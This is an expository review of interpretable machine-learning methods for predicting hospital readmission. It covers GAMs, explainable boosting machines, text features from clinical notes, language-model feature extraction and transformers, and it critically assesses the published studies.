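Adding inputs to a regression can improve it more than replacing it with a black-box model. In *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues (2024) predicted unplanned readmission at 38 Japanese hospitals. They trained their models on discharges from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on 118,074 discharges from 2018. Their regression used a penalty called LASSO, which sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero.

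| Inputs offered to the model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| 1,543, including blood tests | 0.755 | 0.764 | 0.009 |

The researchers expected the gap to widen as they added inputs, but it narrowed. They point out that nearly all their inputs were yes-or-no codes. A single weight can fully describe the effect of a yes-or-no input if that effect doesn't depend on other inputs, so the trees had less of an advantage. The larger regression is more accurate than the smaller one, but a clinician would struggle to read it if the penalty left many of the 1,543 weights nonzero.

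### Replacing straight lines with curves

For a number such as age or temperature, logistic regression assumes that each extra unit changes the log-odds by the same amount. This is often wrong, since both a very low and a very high body temperature are dangerous. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

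Each function *f* can have any shape the data support. To get a prediction, a clinician reads one value off each function's curve, adds the values to the baseline *β*₀, and converts the total to a probability. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, which are plotted as heat maps.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used such a model to predict death from pneumonia. The model's age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.35 at 86, and then levels off. The difference of 0.62 means that an 86-year-old has about 1.9 times the odds of death of a 40-year-old whose other inputs are the same, leaving aside the terms that pair age with another input. One of those terms pairs age with cancer. Cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults, a pattern that separate curves for age and cancer could not have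 shown.

The age curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that changes in insurance and activity at retirement might explain the jump at 67, but they can't rule out a quirk of the data. Similar jumps probably occur in black-box models, where nobody would see them.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a modern GAM that builds its curves from small decision trees. The algorithm fits a small tree using only the first input, then fits another to the remaining error using only the second, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses a single input, the software can add up all the age trees to make one age curve. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, trees can also capture sudden jumps that smoother GAMs miss.

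### The asthma problem

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to help doctors decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that produced readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than average. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission could have led doctors to send them home.

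The project's researchers knew how to correct how the neural network handled asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the network contained.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on 14,199 of these patients. The same asthma pattern was visible in the model. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-learning program had missed both of these patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern without anyone noticing.

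With a GAM, an editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. Redrawing the asthma term requires medical judgement, because the data don't show how patients with asthma would have fared without intensive care. Either fix may be incomplete if a related input, such as chronic lung disease, reflects some of the same pattern.

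Readmission models can contain similar patterns. In a second model by Caruana and colleagues, having 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered a patient's predicted risk of readmission. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis, and the researchers think regular care protected them. The invented patient might also have a hundred visits on her record, in which case the model would lower her predicted risk even though she came to hospital because she had missed dialysis sessions.

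Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model on both tasks. For readmission, they trained the models on data from 195,901 patients and tested them on 100,823 from the following year, using 3,956 inputs that included summaries of doctors' notes.

| Model | AUROC, pneumonia death | AUROC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
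| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

For readmission, boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.031 AUROC, and a GAM without pairs closed 0.027 of that gap. The pneumonia results suggest that the GAM did better largely because it used exact values. The logistic regression for pneumonia used ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 40 to 54. When the researchers gave the GAM with pairs the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its advantage over logistic regression.

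### How many curves can clinicians check?

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a team could review in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues present the six largest contributions for each of three patients to show that the larger model is readable. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had 40 hospital admissions on record, 19 in the past year. They say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. A clinician could therefore check a single prediction, but finding another problem like the asthma one would mean looking through thousands of terms.

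*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as "completely interpretable". Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, tested how far that holds in practice. They used 15,589 intensive care stays at a German university hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. From 1,423 possible inputs, they built an EBM with 80 curves for single inputs and five terms for pairs of inputs. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed all 85.

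The review took four hours, or about three minutes per term. The team found problems with 33 terms and removed 18, including all five pairs, which they could read but not interpret medically. Five of the removed curves involved a blood-clotting test that the hospital had started measuring differently in 2019, so the old pattern no longer applied, a fault the team could not have seen in a black-box model.

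The reviewers also struggled to decide which curves to remove, and the researchers doubt that another team would make the same choices. They noticed that they were explaining odd shapes without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to understand, they tended to trust the algorithm, which defeats the purpose of a review. Many of the curves that were hardest to understand showed trends or spreads over a fixed number of hours, so choosing inputs that clinicians already use, such as the latest heart rate, would probably help more than drawing better graphs.

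With the remaining 67 curves, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.665 for boosted trees using all 1,423 inputs and 0.587 for logistic regression. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the EBM or the boosted trees predicted better, and the two were also close when the researchers retrained them on MIMIC-IV (0.760 and 0.772). The team removed a fifth of the EBM's terms without making it measurably less accurate than the boosted trees, but this doesn't show that an EBM would match them in predicting readmission after discharge home.

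### Boosted trees on named codes

Boosted trees can be impossible to follow even when they use the same readable inputs as a GAM. Suppose one tree splits on diuretic use only for patients who stayed more than four days. The drug's effect on the prediction then depends on the length of stay. A later tree may split on the drug only for patients with heart failure, and another only for patients over 70, so no single weight or curve describes the drug's effect. An EBM avoids this by limiting each tree to one input or one pair of inputs.

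The best model by Najafi and colleagues has 300 trees, each with up to 31 endpoints. Even a clinician who followed a patient through every tree and added up the results would not learn how much any one diagnosis contributed.

The model's inputs are easy to understand. The researchers linked diagnosis codes to a disease catalogue called Mondo, so that related codes share a parent category, and reduced entries such as "metformin 500 mg" to the ingredient. They sorted laboratory tests into eight groups, mostly by organ system, and counted the tests and abnormal results in each. The counts show how many of the invented patient's kidney tests were abnormal, but not how abnormal they were. The model also excludes the 28% of prescription records that the researchers couldn't match to an ingredient. Of the 23,430 inputs, 14,905 are unchanged diagnosis codes with no match in Mondo.

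The researchers trained six kinds of model on the same admissions. They compared the named inputs with a version in which BioClinicalBERT, a transformer, converted the titles of diagnosis and procedure codes into lists of numbers. It received only these titles, such as "type 2 diabetes without complications", and no discharge notes.

| Model | AUROC, code titles through BERT | AUROC, named inputs | Difference |
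|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.736 | 0.741 | +0.005 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.732 | 0.737 | +0.005 |
| Neural network | 0.732 | 0.732 | −0.001 |
| Graph neural network | 0.727 | 0.724 | −0.003 |
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 0.705 | −0.012 |
| Random forest | 0.701 | 0.697 | −0.004 |

The paper's text contradicts these results. It gives the advantage of named inputs as 0.028 for LightGBM (95% interval 0.026 to 0.031) and 0.010 for logistic regression, but the table shows a gain of only 0.005 for LightGBM and a loss for logistic regression. According to the text, the remaining models also favour named inputs, but in the table only XGBoost does. Another passage in the paper acknowledges that logistic regression did better with BERT, so the table is probably right and the quoted differences wrong. If so, named inputs don't clearly beat the BERT version but match it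 closely, which is useful for anyone who wants readable inputs.

The comparison with models that read notes is weaker still, because the patients differ. Najafi and colleagues compare their AUROC of 0.741 with 0.727 for a model by Almeida and colleagues, who included only admissions with a discharge summary. Adding notes raised that model's AUROC from 0.704 to 0.727 on the same patients. Najafi and colleagues did not test a model that combined their inputs with notes, and they call their result competitive with note-based models rather than superior.

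The gap of 0.036 between boosted trees and logistic regression also doesn't measure how much performance is lost by requiring a transparent model. The regression treats the effect of length of stay as a straight line, so the second day counts for as much as the thirtieth. A GAM could correct that, but the researchers didn't try one. They also left out the number of earlier admissions, which is one of the strongest predictors in other readmission studies and might have improved both models.

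A much smaller model might perform almost as well. The model that used only administrative inputs reached an AUROC of 0.70, and those inputs come from eight fields: age, length of stay, admission type, where the patient came from and went to, insurance, race and marital status. That model also used boosted trees, but an additive model of these fields would need only eight terms. Clinicians could then see how much a patient's race or insurance changed her predicted risk, and decide whether those fields should affect it.

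### Models with explanations attached

Some papers call boosted trees "explainable" because researchers can run SHAP on them afterwards. *The Price of Explainability in Machine Learning Models for 100-Day Readmission Prediction* (Soliman, 2023) compares two black-box models, boosted trees and a neural network, in Swedish patients with heart failure. The boosted trees had a slightly higher AUPRC, 0.68 against 0.66, and the paper concludes that transparency need not reduce performance. The result shows that boosted trees can match a neural network, but it doesn't show whether a transparent model would perform worse.

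*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, April 2026) has the same problem. Adisa used 26 inputs from 415,231 MIMIC-IV admissions, training the models on earlier admissions and testing them on later ones. XGBoost performed best, with an AUROC of 0.696. It combines the inputs through 300 trees, so it is not transparent and needs a separate explanation. Adisa's SHAP explanations, however, describe LightGBM, a second set of boosted trees with an AUROC of 0.689.

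Those explanations mostly point to admissions in the past year, which had an average contribution of 0.085, four times that of the next input, the number of medications. A nurse using the HOSPITAL score already counts earlier admissions. The paper also suggests that a patient flagged for high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, could be referred to a kidney specialist, but the model had no laboratory results and could not have flagged anyone for that reason.

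Adisa reports that the framework matches or beats LACE, but takes the LACE range of 0.60 to 0.68 from earlier publications instead of scoring the same patients with LACE. The claim of well-calibrated probabilities also needs checking. About 18% of the test patients were readmitted, so predicting an 18% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.148. LightGBM's score of 0.146 was barely better than that, and XGBoost's 0.217 was much worse. The likely cause is the extra weight that training gave to readmitted patients.

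The study includes a transparent model, a logistic regression on the same 26 inputs, which are few enough for a clinician to read. Its AUROC was 0.675, 0.021 below XGBoost's. Its Brier score was 0.224, so a hospital would have to recalibrate it before showing anyone its predicted risks.

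## Turning the note into features a clinician can read

The coded record doesn't show that the invented patient missed her dialysis, lives alone and turned down rehabilitation. A transparent model can use these facts only after they are turned into named inputs. Researchers have tried counting words, grouping words into topics, picking out the names of conditions, and asking a language model questions about the note. Word counts are easy to check but lose most of the note's meaning. A language model's answers keep much more of it, but nobody can follow how the model arrived at them.

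### Weighted word counts

The simplest method ignores word order and counts how often each word occurs in a note. Very common words would dominate the counts, so researchers usually apply a weighting called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight of word *t* in note *d* = tf(*t*, *d*) × log(*N* / df(*t*))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the note, *N* is the number of notes in the collection, and df is the number of those notes that contain the word. A word found in every note gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The table applies the formula to the invented note, using an assumed collection of 10,000 notes and made-up values of df.

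| Word | Times in the note | Notes containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dialysis | 3 | 400 | 9.66 |
| declined | 1 | 1,000 | 2.30 |
| alone | 1 | 2,000 | 1.61 |
| patient | 1 | 9,500 | 0.05 |

Software varies in the details. The widely used scikit-learn library adds 1 to the logarithm, so that even a word that appears in every note keeps some weight, and then rescales each note's weights so that long notes don't get larger totals.

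A logistic regression can take these weights as its inputs. A clinician can then look up the coefficient for any word, but the word's meaning may depend on its context. "Declined" has the same coefficient whether the patient declined rehabilitation or her kidney function declined. Counting pairs of words, such as "lives alone", recovers some of that context but adds many more inputs.

### Topic models

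A topic model reduces thousands of words to a few dozen themes. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each note as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The chance that a word in note *d* is the word *w* is:

P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ P(topic *k* | *d*) × P(*w* | topic *k*)

The algorithm uses only the word counts and looks for topics and mixtures that fit them. Words that often occur in the same notes, such as "dialysis", "fistula" and "potassium", tend to end up in the same topic. Researchers then name each topic based on their own interpretation of its most probable words.

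The model might represent the invented note as 50% kidney disease, 30% heart and breathing problems, and 20% discharge planning. If "dialysis" makes up 4% of the words in the kidney topic and almost none elsewhere, the model predicts that about 2% of the words in her note will be "dialysis". The regression takes the topic percentages as inputs, and they are much quicker to read than thousands of word weights. But the note covers her home situation in two words, "Lives alone", which would barely change the percentages.

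### Words and topics in a psychiatric unit

Boag, Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), in *Hard for humans, hard for machines*, tried both methods on all 5,076 admissions to a Boston hospital's psychiatric unit from 2009 to 2016. They predicted readmission for any cause within 180 days, which followed 23% of admissions. They kept 11,062 words after removing the very common and very rare ones, and also fitted 75 topics. Their "demographics" were age, sex, race, insurance and the Charlson score.

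| Inputs | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, best of four model types |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.668 | 0.675 |
| Topics | 0.661 | 0.663 |
| Words | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Demographics and topics | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Demographics and words | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Demographics, words and topics | 0.696 | 0.701 |
| The same, plus earlier psychiatric admissions | 0.726 | 0.726 |

Boosted trees did best with demographics alone (AUROC 0.675), a linear support vector machine (another kind of weighted sum) did best with demographics, words and topics (0.701), and logistic regression did best with all the inputs (0.726). Because the best model changes, it is fairer to compare the inputs using logistic regression throughout. Words and topics raised its AUROC by 0.028. Adding a single number, the count of psychiatric admissions in the past year, raised it by another 0.030, about as much as the whole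 text of the note had. The researchers didn't test demographics and earlier admissions without the note, so we can't tell from this study how much the note adds to a history that the coded record already contains.

The published margins of error are too narrow. The best model's interval, 0.725 to 0.727, reflects only the variation across 100 repeats of the tuning, all scored on the same 1,523 test admissions. With 349 readmissions in that group, a different sample of patients could easily move the AUROC by 0.03 either way. The researchers also give 5,076 as the number of admissions in one place and the number of patients in another, and they don't say whether they kept each patient's stays together when they split the data.

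The paper lists the 20 largest weights in its best regression. These include the weights for earlier psychiatric admissions, the Charlson score, words about pregnancy and family, and topics covering family relationships and psychosis. A psychiatrist could discuss this list with a colleague, but it leaves out about 11,000 smaller weights that also affect the prediction.

Topics have done better in a narrower group of patients. *Hospital Re-Admission Prediction Using Named Entity Recognition and Explainable Machine Learning* describes a study in which Rumshisky and colleagues used 75 topics to predict 30-day readmission in 4,687 patients with major depression. The AUROC was 0.784 with topics and 0.618 for a baseline model. The patients in the 2021 study had 44 categories of diagnosis. In such a mixed group, topics may mostly distinguish between illnesses rather than between high-risk and low-risk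 patients.

### Psychiatrists and students reading the same notes

Boag and colleagues also asked people to predict readmission from the discharge notes and demographic data. The raters were three psychiatrists with at least five years' experience and four graduate students with no postgraduate training in psychiatry or psychology. They judged 25 cases without feedback and then 50 more, learning the right answer after each one. The researchers scored those 50 by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of readmitted patients and the share of other patients that a rater identified correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

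| Rater or model | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, average | 0.484 | 0.527 |
| Students, average | 0.635 | 0.655 |
| Rule: five or more psychiatric admissions in the past year | 0.706 | 0.640 |
| Support vector machine, demographics | 0.770 | 0.680 |
| Support vector machine, demographics, words and topics | 0.651 | 0.620 |

The paper concludes that the models outperformed people on average. That holds for the psychiatrists, who did no better than guessing, but the students roughly matched the model that used words and topics, and had higher plain accuracy than it did.

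Fifty cases are too few to rank the raters with confidence. Only 14 of the 50 patients (28%) were readmitted, so identifying one more of them raises a rater's balanced accuracy by 0.036. The sample also seems to have been unusual, because the demographic model did best on these cases but worst on the full test set.

The raters also had less information than a clinician on the ward. They weren't given the patient's number of previous psychiatric admissions, and neither were the models in the table. A crude rule based on that number alone scored 0.706. A psychiatrist in practice has met the patient and may have delayed the discharge of someone who seemed likely to relapse. The result is therefore weak evidence about clinical judgement, but it suggests that these notes contain few obvious clues that the word counts missed. Feedback raised the students' accuracy by about ten percentage points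 but made little difference to the psychiatrists', perhaps because the psychiatrists found it harder to set aside their existing beliefs.

### Picking out named conditions

Concept extraction finds medical terms in a note and records whether each applies to the patient. In the invented note, a program might mark "breathlessness" and "fluid overload" as present. A clinician can compare the resulting list of conditions with the chart. Programs designed to find diseases and symptoms would probably miss that the patient lives alone and refused rehabilitation.

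Negation causes many of the errors. *Hospital Re-Admission Prediction Using Named Entity Recognition and Explainable Machine Learning* used a transformer that recognizes 107 types of medical term, but the model marked conditions as present even when the note ruled them out. The researchers added a program that looks for negating phrases. It caught "deny" and "no sign of" but missed "negative for" and "nor". It also marked "heart failure" and "renal failure" as absent because it treated the word "failure" as a negation. The researchers corrected these rules by hand. A team that removes common words before this step should keep "no" and "not", which are on many standard removal lists.

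The researchers kept 99 terms and trained several models on 3,800 patients from MIMIC-III. Boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.889, which is suspiciously high. Three words, "chest", "pain" and "infarct", accounted for 84% of the importance in the decision tree the researchers used to choose features. It is hard to believe that these words predict readmission within a month so well. The notes of readmitted patients may differ from the other notes for some reason unrelated to readmission, such as how the researchers selected or processed them.

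The researchers also balanced the sample so that half the patients were readmitted, compared with 5.7% before balancing. In the test data, 85% of the patients the model flagged had been readmitted. At the original 5.7% rate, only about 25% of flagged patients would be readmitted, if the model still flagged the same share of readmitted patients and the same share of the others. The model is also still a black box, even though its inputs are readable.

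Hospitals can also write their own lists of key terms. Aydın, Karaca and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods*, searched the discharge notes of 622 patients in Turkey for 12 themes, including missed medication, unemployment and lack of social support. A logistic regression on these themes and structured data had an AUROC of 0.602 for readmission within a year. With TF-IDF it was 0.594, a difference well within the margin of error. An untuned transformer's representation of the text did no better. The published comparison doesn't include a model using structured data alone, so it doesn't show whether the themes helped.

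Only 11 of the 622 notes mentioned a lack of social support. Three of those patients returned, which is too few to estimate an effect. Some of the other 611 patients must also have lacked support, but their notes didn't mention it. *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission* (2025) used a language model to find social risk factors in notes and had the same problem. Lack of social support and limited transport were associated with readmission, but few notes recorded some of the factors, so the researchers urge clinicians to document them more consistently.

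### Asking a language model questions

A large language model can answer questions about a note even when its wording isn't on a keyword list. A clinician might ask "Did the patient decline care that the team recommended?", and the model could answer yes for the invented patient even if her note had said "prefers to go straight home". The answers then become inputs to a small regression.

McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, tested this approach with Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers without sending notes elsewhere. They split each note into chunks of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked the same questions about each chunk. They scored each answer by dividing the model's probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.36 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no" gave a score of 0.9. For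 each question, they used the highest score from any chunk as an input to a logistic regression.

Taking the highest value lets a single mention decide the answer for the whole note. This suits a fact that appears only once, but one misread passage can also produce a false "yes", and longer notes offer more chances for this error. The researchers used at most four chunks per note, so part of a very long note could go unread.

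For 30-day readmission, they asked 12 questions about patients in MIMIC-III. Ten asked whether the patient had one of the ten most common diagnoses, and the other two asked about chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening.

| Inputs to the model | AUROC (each ± about 0.02) |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, 30,000 words | 0.694 |
| ClinicalBERT, a fine-tuned transformer | 0.661 |
| The ten diagnosis codes from the record | 0.645 |
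| 12 questions, answers as probabilities | 0.626 |
| TF-IDF, 100 words | 0.613 |
| 12 questions, answers as yes or no | 0.603 |
| No regression: the language model predicts readmission directly | 0.579 |

The readable model scored 0.068 lower than the model with 30,000 word weights. That is a large gap, but the test gave little opportunity to show the value of the questions, because most of them asked for diagnoses that the hospital already had as codes. The researchers chose these so that they could check the answers against the codes. None of the questions asked about missed treatment, living alone or refused care. The results also cast further doubt on the AUROC of 0.889 from 99 terms. A model with a far larger vocabulary reached only 0.694 on notes from the same database, though the two studies selected their patients differently.

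Coronary atherosclerosis was one of the regression's most heavily weighted inputs when the language model supplied the diagnoses, but not when the researchers used the real codes, so they suspect that the language model answered that question badly. They also tested 105 questions that a radiologist wrote for chest X-ray reports. One sign of a collapsed lung lowered the predicted probability of a related finding when it should have raised it, probably because radiologists who spot such an urgent problem often don't report the lesser one.

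McInerney and colleagues recommend asking the language model about facts that a reader can verify in the record. Asking "Is the patient at risk of death?" might improve a model that predicts death, but the language model would then be making the prediction itself, and the clinician would have nothing to check.

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers improved the AUROC from 0.603 to 0.626, but it makes the answers harder to verify. A chart reviewer can confirm that the invented patient lives alone, but can't say whether 0.3 is the right answer for someone whose daughter visits every day. The probabilities can also carry information that has little to do with the question, and the regression may learn to use it.

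### Letting the language model choose the questions

Clinicians may not know which questions will predict readmission. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, had a language model suggest them and used patient data to decide which to keep. A concept bottleneck model is one whose prediction depends only on a small set of named concepts, such as "Does the note mention a history of drug use?" The method works as follows:

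1. A language model lists key phrases from every note, and a regression finds which phrases predict the outcome. The language model turns the most useful ones into an initial set of questions.
2. The algorithm removes one question and takes a random part of the training data, for example half. It looks for phrases that improve the prediction beyond what the remaining questions provide.
3. The language model reads these phrases and proposes replacement questions. For example, "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" might lead to "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
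4. The language model answers each proposed question for every patient.
5. The algorithm compares the new set of questions with the old one on the rest of the training data, and decides whether to accept the change.
6. It repeats the process for each question, over several rounds.

In the simplest version, the chance of accepting a new question is:

acceptance probability = min(1, P(held-out outcomes | new questions) / P(held-out outcomes | old questions))

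A new question always replaces the old one if it makes the held-out outcomes more probable. If it makes them half as probable, it still has a 50% chance of replacing the old one, which stops the search from settling too early on a mediocre set. The language model can make poor suggestions without ruining the result, because they are usually rejected when checked against the data. In a simulation on MIMIC-IV notes, the researchers generated the outcomes from five known social factors. The method needed only 400 notes to predict as well as a model that had the right questions from the start.

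The researchers then tried the method at a hospital that already had a model for predicting readmission after heart failure. That model used laboratory results and nursing measurements and had an AUROC of 0.60. They added four questions about the notes, trained the expanded model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others. The AUROC rose to 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. Two other ways of using a language model to choose the questions reached 0.59, and word counts reached 0.52.

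Four clinicians rated each input's relevance to readmission from 1 to 3. The questions from this method averaged 2.5, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods and for the main inputs of the existing model. The clinicians liked that some of the questions were about things the hospital could change, such as whether anyone had booked a follow-up appointment. The ratings don't measure whether the language model answered the questions correctly.

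The final model is also harder to read than a single set of four questions, because the algorithm averages the predictions of the different sets it passes through. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the sets, a "complex medical history" in 59% and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%. A clinician who wants to check a prediction must look at all of these sets, or use only one and lose the benefit of averaging. "Complex medical history" is also so vague that two reviewers could easily disagree about it.

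### A team of language models

SNOW (Scalable Note-to-Outcome Workflow) divides the work among several language-model agents, which propose features, extract the values, check them, and combine them into one row per patient for a logistic regression. For comparison, clinicians first created features by hand, such as how much of each biopsy sample contained tumour, from the notes of 147 patients with prostate cancer. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within five years.

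In the first set of results, structured data alone gave an AUROC of 0.691. Adding features that a language model extracted following clinicians' instructions raised it to 0.732. SNOW's features gave 0.761 and the handmade ones 0.771. In a later version of the analysis, SNOW was slightly ahead, with 0.767 against 0.762. Only 11 patients had a recurrence, so the margin of error is roughly 0.17 either way, which is too wide to show which of these two sets of features is better. The developers' own uncertainty estimates are much smaller because they come from reshuffling the same 147 patients 50 times.

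The saving in labour is more convincing. SNOW took 12 hours and needed five hours of a clinician's time, about one forty-eighth of the effort needed to do the work by hand. The later version also includes 2,084 patients with heart failure from MIMIC-IV. For these patients, SNOW's features predicted death with an AUROC of 0.851 at 30 days and 0.763 at one year, better than structured data alone or automatic representations of the text. Nobody created features by hand for these patients, so the test shows that SNOW's features were useful, but not whether they were correct.

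### How one wrong answer changes the risk

In all of these language-model methods, a clinician can read the final regression but can't see how the language model produced the answers used as its inputs. An error in those answers carries into the regression, even though the regression itself looks clear.

Suppose a hospital uses a small regression with four yes-or-no questions about the note. The patient and the weights in this example are invented. The patient's baseline, which includes her earlier emergency visit, is −1.9 on the log-odds scale. The correct answer to all four questions is yes, which raises her total to −0.5, a risk of 38%.

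| Question | Weight | Her risk if only this answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did she miss treatment before admission? | +0.7 | 23% |
| Did she decline recommended care? | +0.6 | 25% |
| Does she live alone? | +0.4 | 29% |
| Is a follow-up visit due within a week? | −0.3 | 45% |

If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone above 30%, she would not get a visit if any of the first three errors were made. A language model could easily make one of them. For example, given "Team advised a stay in rehabilitation", it might output that she was going there.

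A clinician can catch such an error if the screen shows the answers along with the predicted risk. Anyone who saw the patient decline care would know that "Declined recommended care: no" is wrong. It also helps to have the language model quote a sentence from the note as evidence for each answer, because a simple program can confirm that the sentence is there. The quotation may still not support the answer, but a clinician can check that in seconds.

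Extraction errors also change what the weights mean. Suppose 40% of patients who live alone return, compared with 20% of the others, which is an odds ratio of 2.67. If a quarter of the extractor's "yes" labels and about 2% of its "no" labels are wrong, the regression's odds ratio will be only about 2.1, because the weight describes patients labeled "yes", some of whom don't live alone. The predictions can still be right on average as long as the extractor keeps making the same errors, but a clinician who reads the weight as the effect of living alone will underestimate that effect.

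### Auditing the answers against the chart

Before using such a model, a hospital should compare the extractor's answers with what clinicians find in the chart. At least two clinicians should read each note without seeing those answers, so that the hospital knows how often they disagree with each other. The reviewers' experience also matters. In *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability*, 26 oncologists, resident doctors and medical students checked facts extracted from cancer records. The experienced clinicians agreed more, and more consistently, than the students.

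Overall accuracy can hide serious errors when a fact is rare. If 2% of notes mention a lack of support, an extractor that always answers "no" is 98% accurate. The hospital needs the precision and recall for each question, but a random sample of 200 notes would contain only about four that mention the problem. Sampling the extractor's "yes" and "no" answers separately would work better.

For example, suppose an extractor processes 1,000 notes and outputs "yes" to "Does the patient live alone?" for 80 of them. The reviewers check all 80 and confirm 60, so the precision is 75%. They also check 230 of the 920 "no" outputs and find five patients who do live alone. At that rate, there would be 20 such patients among the 920, so the extractor found 60 of about 80 and its recall is also about 75%. Its accuracy is 96% even though it missed about a quarter of the patients who live alone. The recall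 estimate is rough because five errors in 230 notes are compatible with anything from about 7 to 46 errors in all 920.

Published accuracy figures often come from easier tasks. *From assistance to autonomy* reports accuracy above 90% for several vital signs that ClinNoteAgents, another team of language models, extracted from 3,544 notes of patients with heart failure. In a study described in *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, five language models averaged more than 96% on prostate scan reports and made no mistakes on prostate measurements, but their scores varied by about 5% with the doctor's writing style. An audit should therefore include notes from many writers and wards, and separately check questions that require judgement.

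The reviewers also need a way to record that the note doesn't mention something. If the regression treats "not mentioned" as "no", a patient whose doctor never asked who she lives with gets the same score as one who lives with her family. Giving "not mentioned" its own weight avoids this, although that weight will partly reflect how thorough the doctors are.

Software can catch some errors. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) used fixed limits to check the values that a language model passes to a program for diagnosing appendicitis in children. A body temperature outside 35 to 42 °C, for instance, is treated as missing. This would stop a reading of 98.6 recorded in Fahrenheit, but such limits can't detect a wrong answer about whether a patient lives alone. They tested the system on artificial notes, which lack the misspellings, abbreviations and copied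 text of real ones.

The hospital should repeat the audit whenever it replaces the language model, rewords a question or introduces a new note template. Any of these can change the errors in the features from those the regression was fitted to, and the predicted risks may then drift even though its weights stay the same.

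## Predicting directly from the note with a transformer

The methods in the previous section turn a note into named features before a regression adds them up. A transformer can calculate a risk directly from the text. Researchers either fine-tune a fairly small transformer on past stays with known outcomes, or prompt a large language model for a prediction without training it on those stays. In both cases the model can use details that nobody thought to define as features, but a clinician can't check the calculation.

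### From text to a risk

Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBert*, adapted Google's transformer BERT to hospital notes. Their model calculates a risk in four steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts an extra token at the front to represent the whole text.
2. It converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that depends on the token and its position.
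3. It passes the vectors through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens.
4. A classification layer converts the extra token's final vector into a probability.

The last step is a logistic regression, but its 768 inputs have no names and no clinical meaning.

For the attention step, the model multiplies each vector by three learned sets of weights to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then calculates how much token *i* should draw on token *j*:

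weight of *j* for *i* = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The sum covers every token in the text, so the weights add up to 1. The model uses the weights to average the values, and the result feeds into the token's new vector.

Suppose the model is updating "dialysis" in the phrase "missed dialysis sessions", and the scaled products for the three words are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so most of the new content for "dialysis" comes from "missed". These numbers are invented. The real model does 12 such calculations in each of its 12 layers.

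In the invented note, "dialysis" refers once to the sessions the patient missed, once to the treatment that cleared the fluid, and once to the plan to resume. Word counts treat all three uses alike, but a transformer gives each its own vector. It can also handle negation. The phrase "no missed dialysis sessions" contains every word of "missed dialysis sessions" but means the opposite because "no" applies to "missed".

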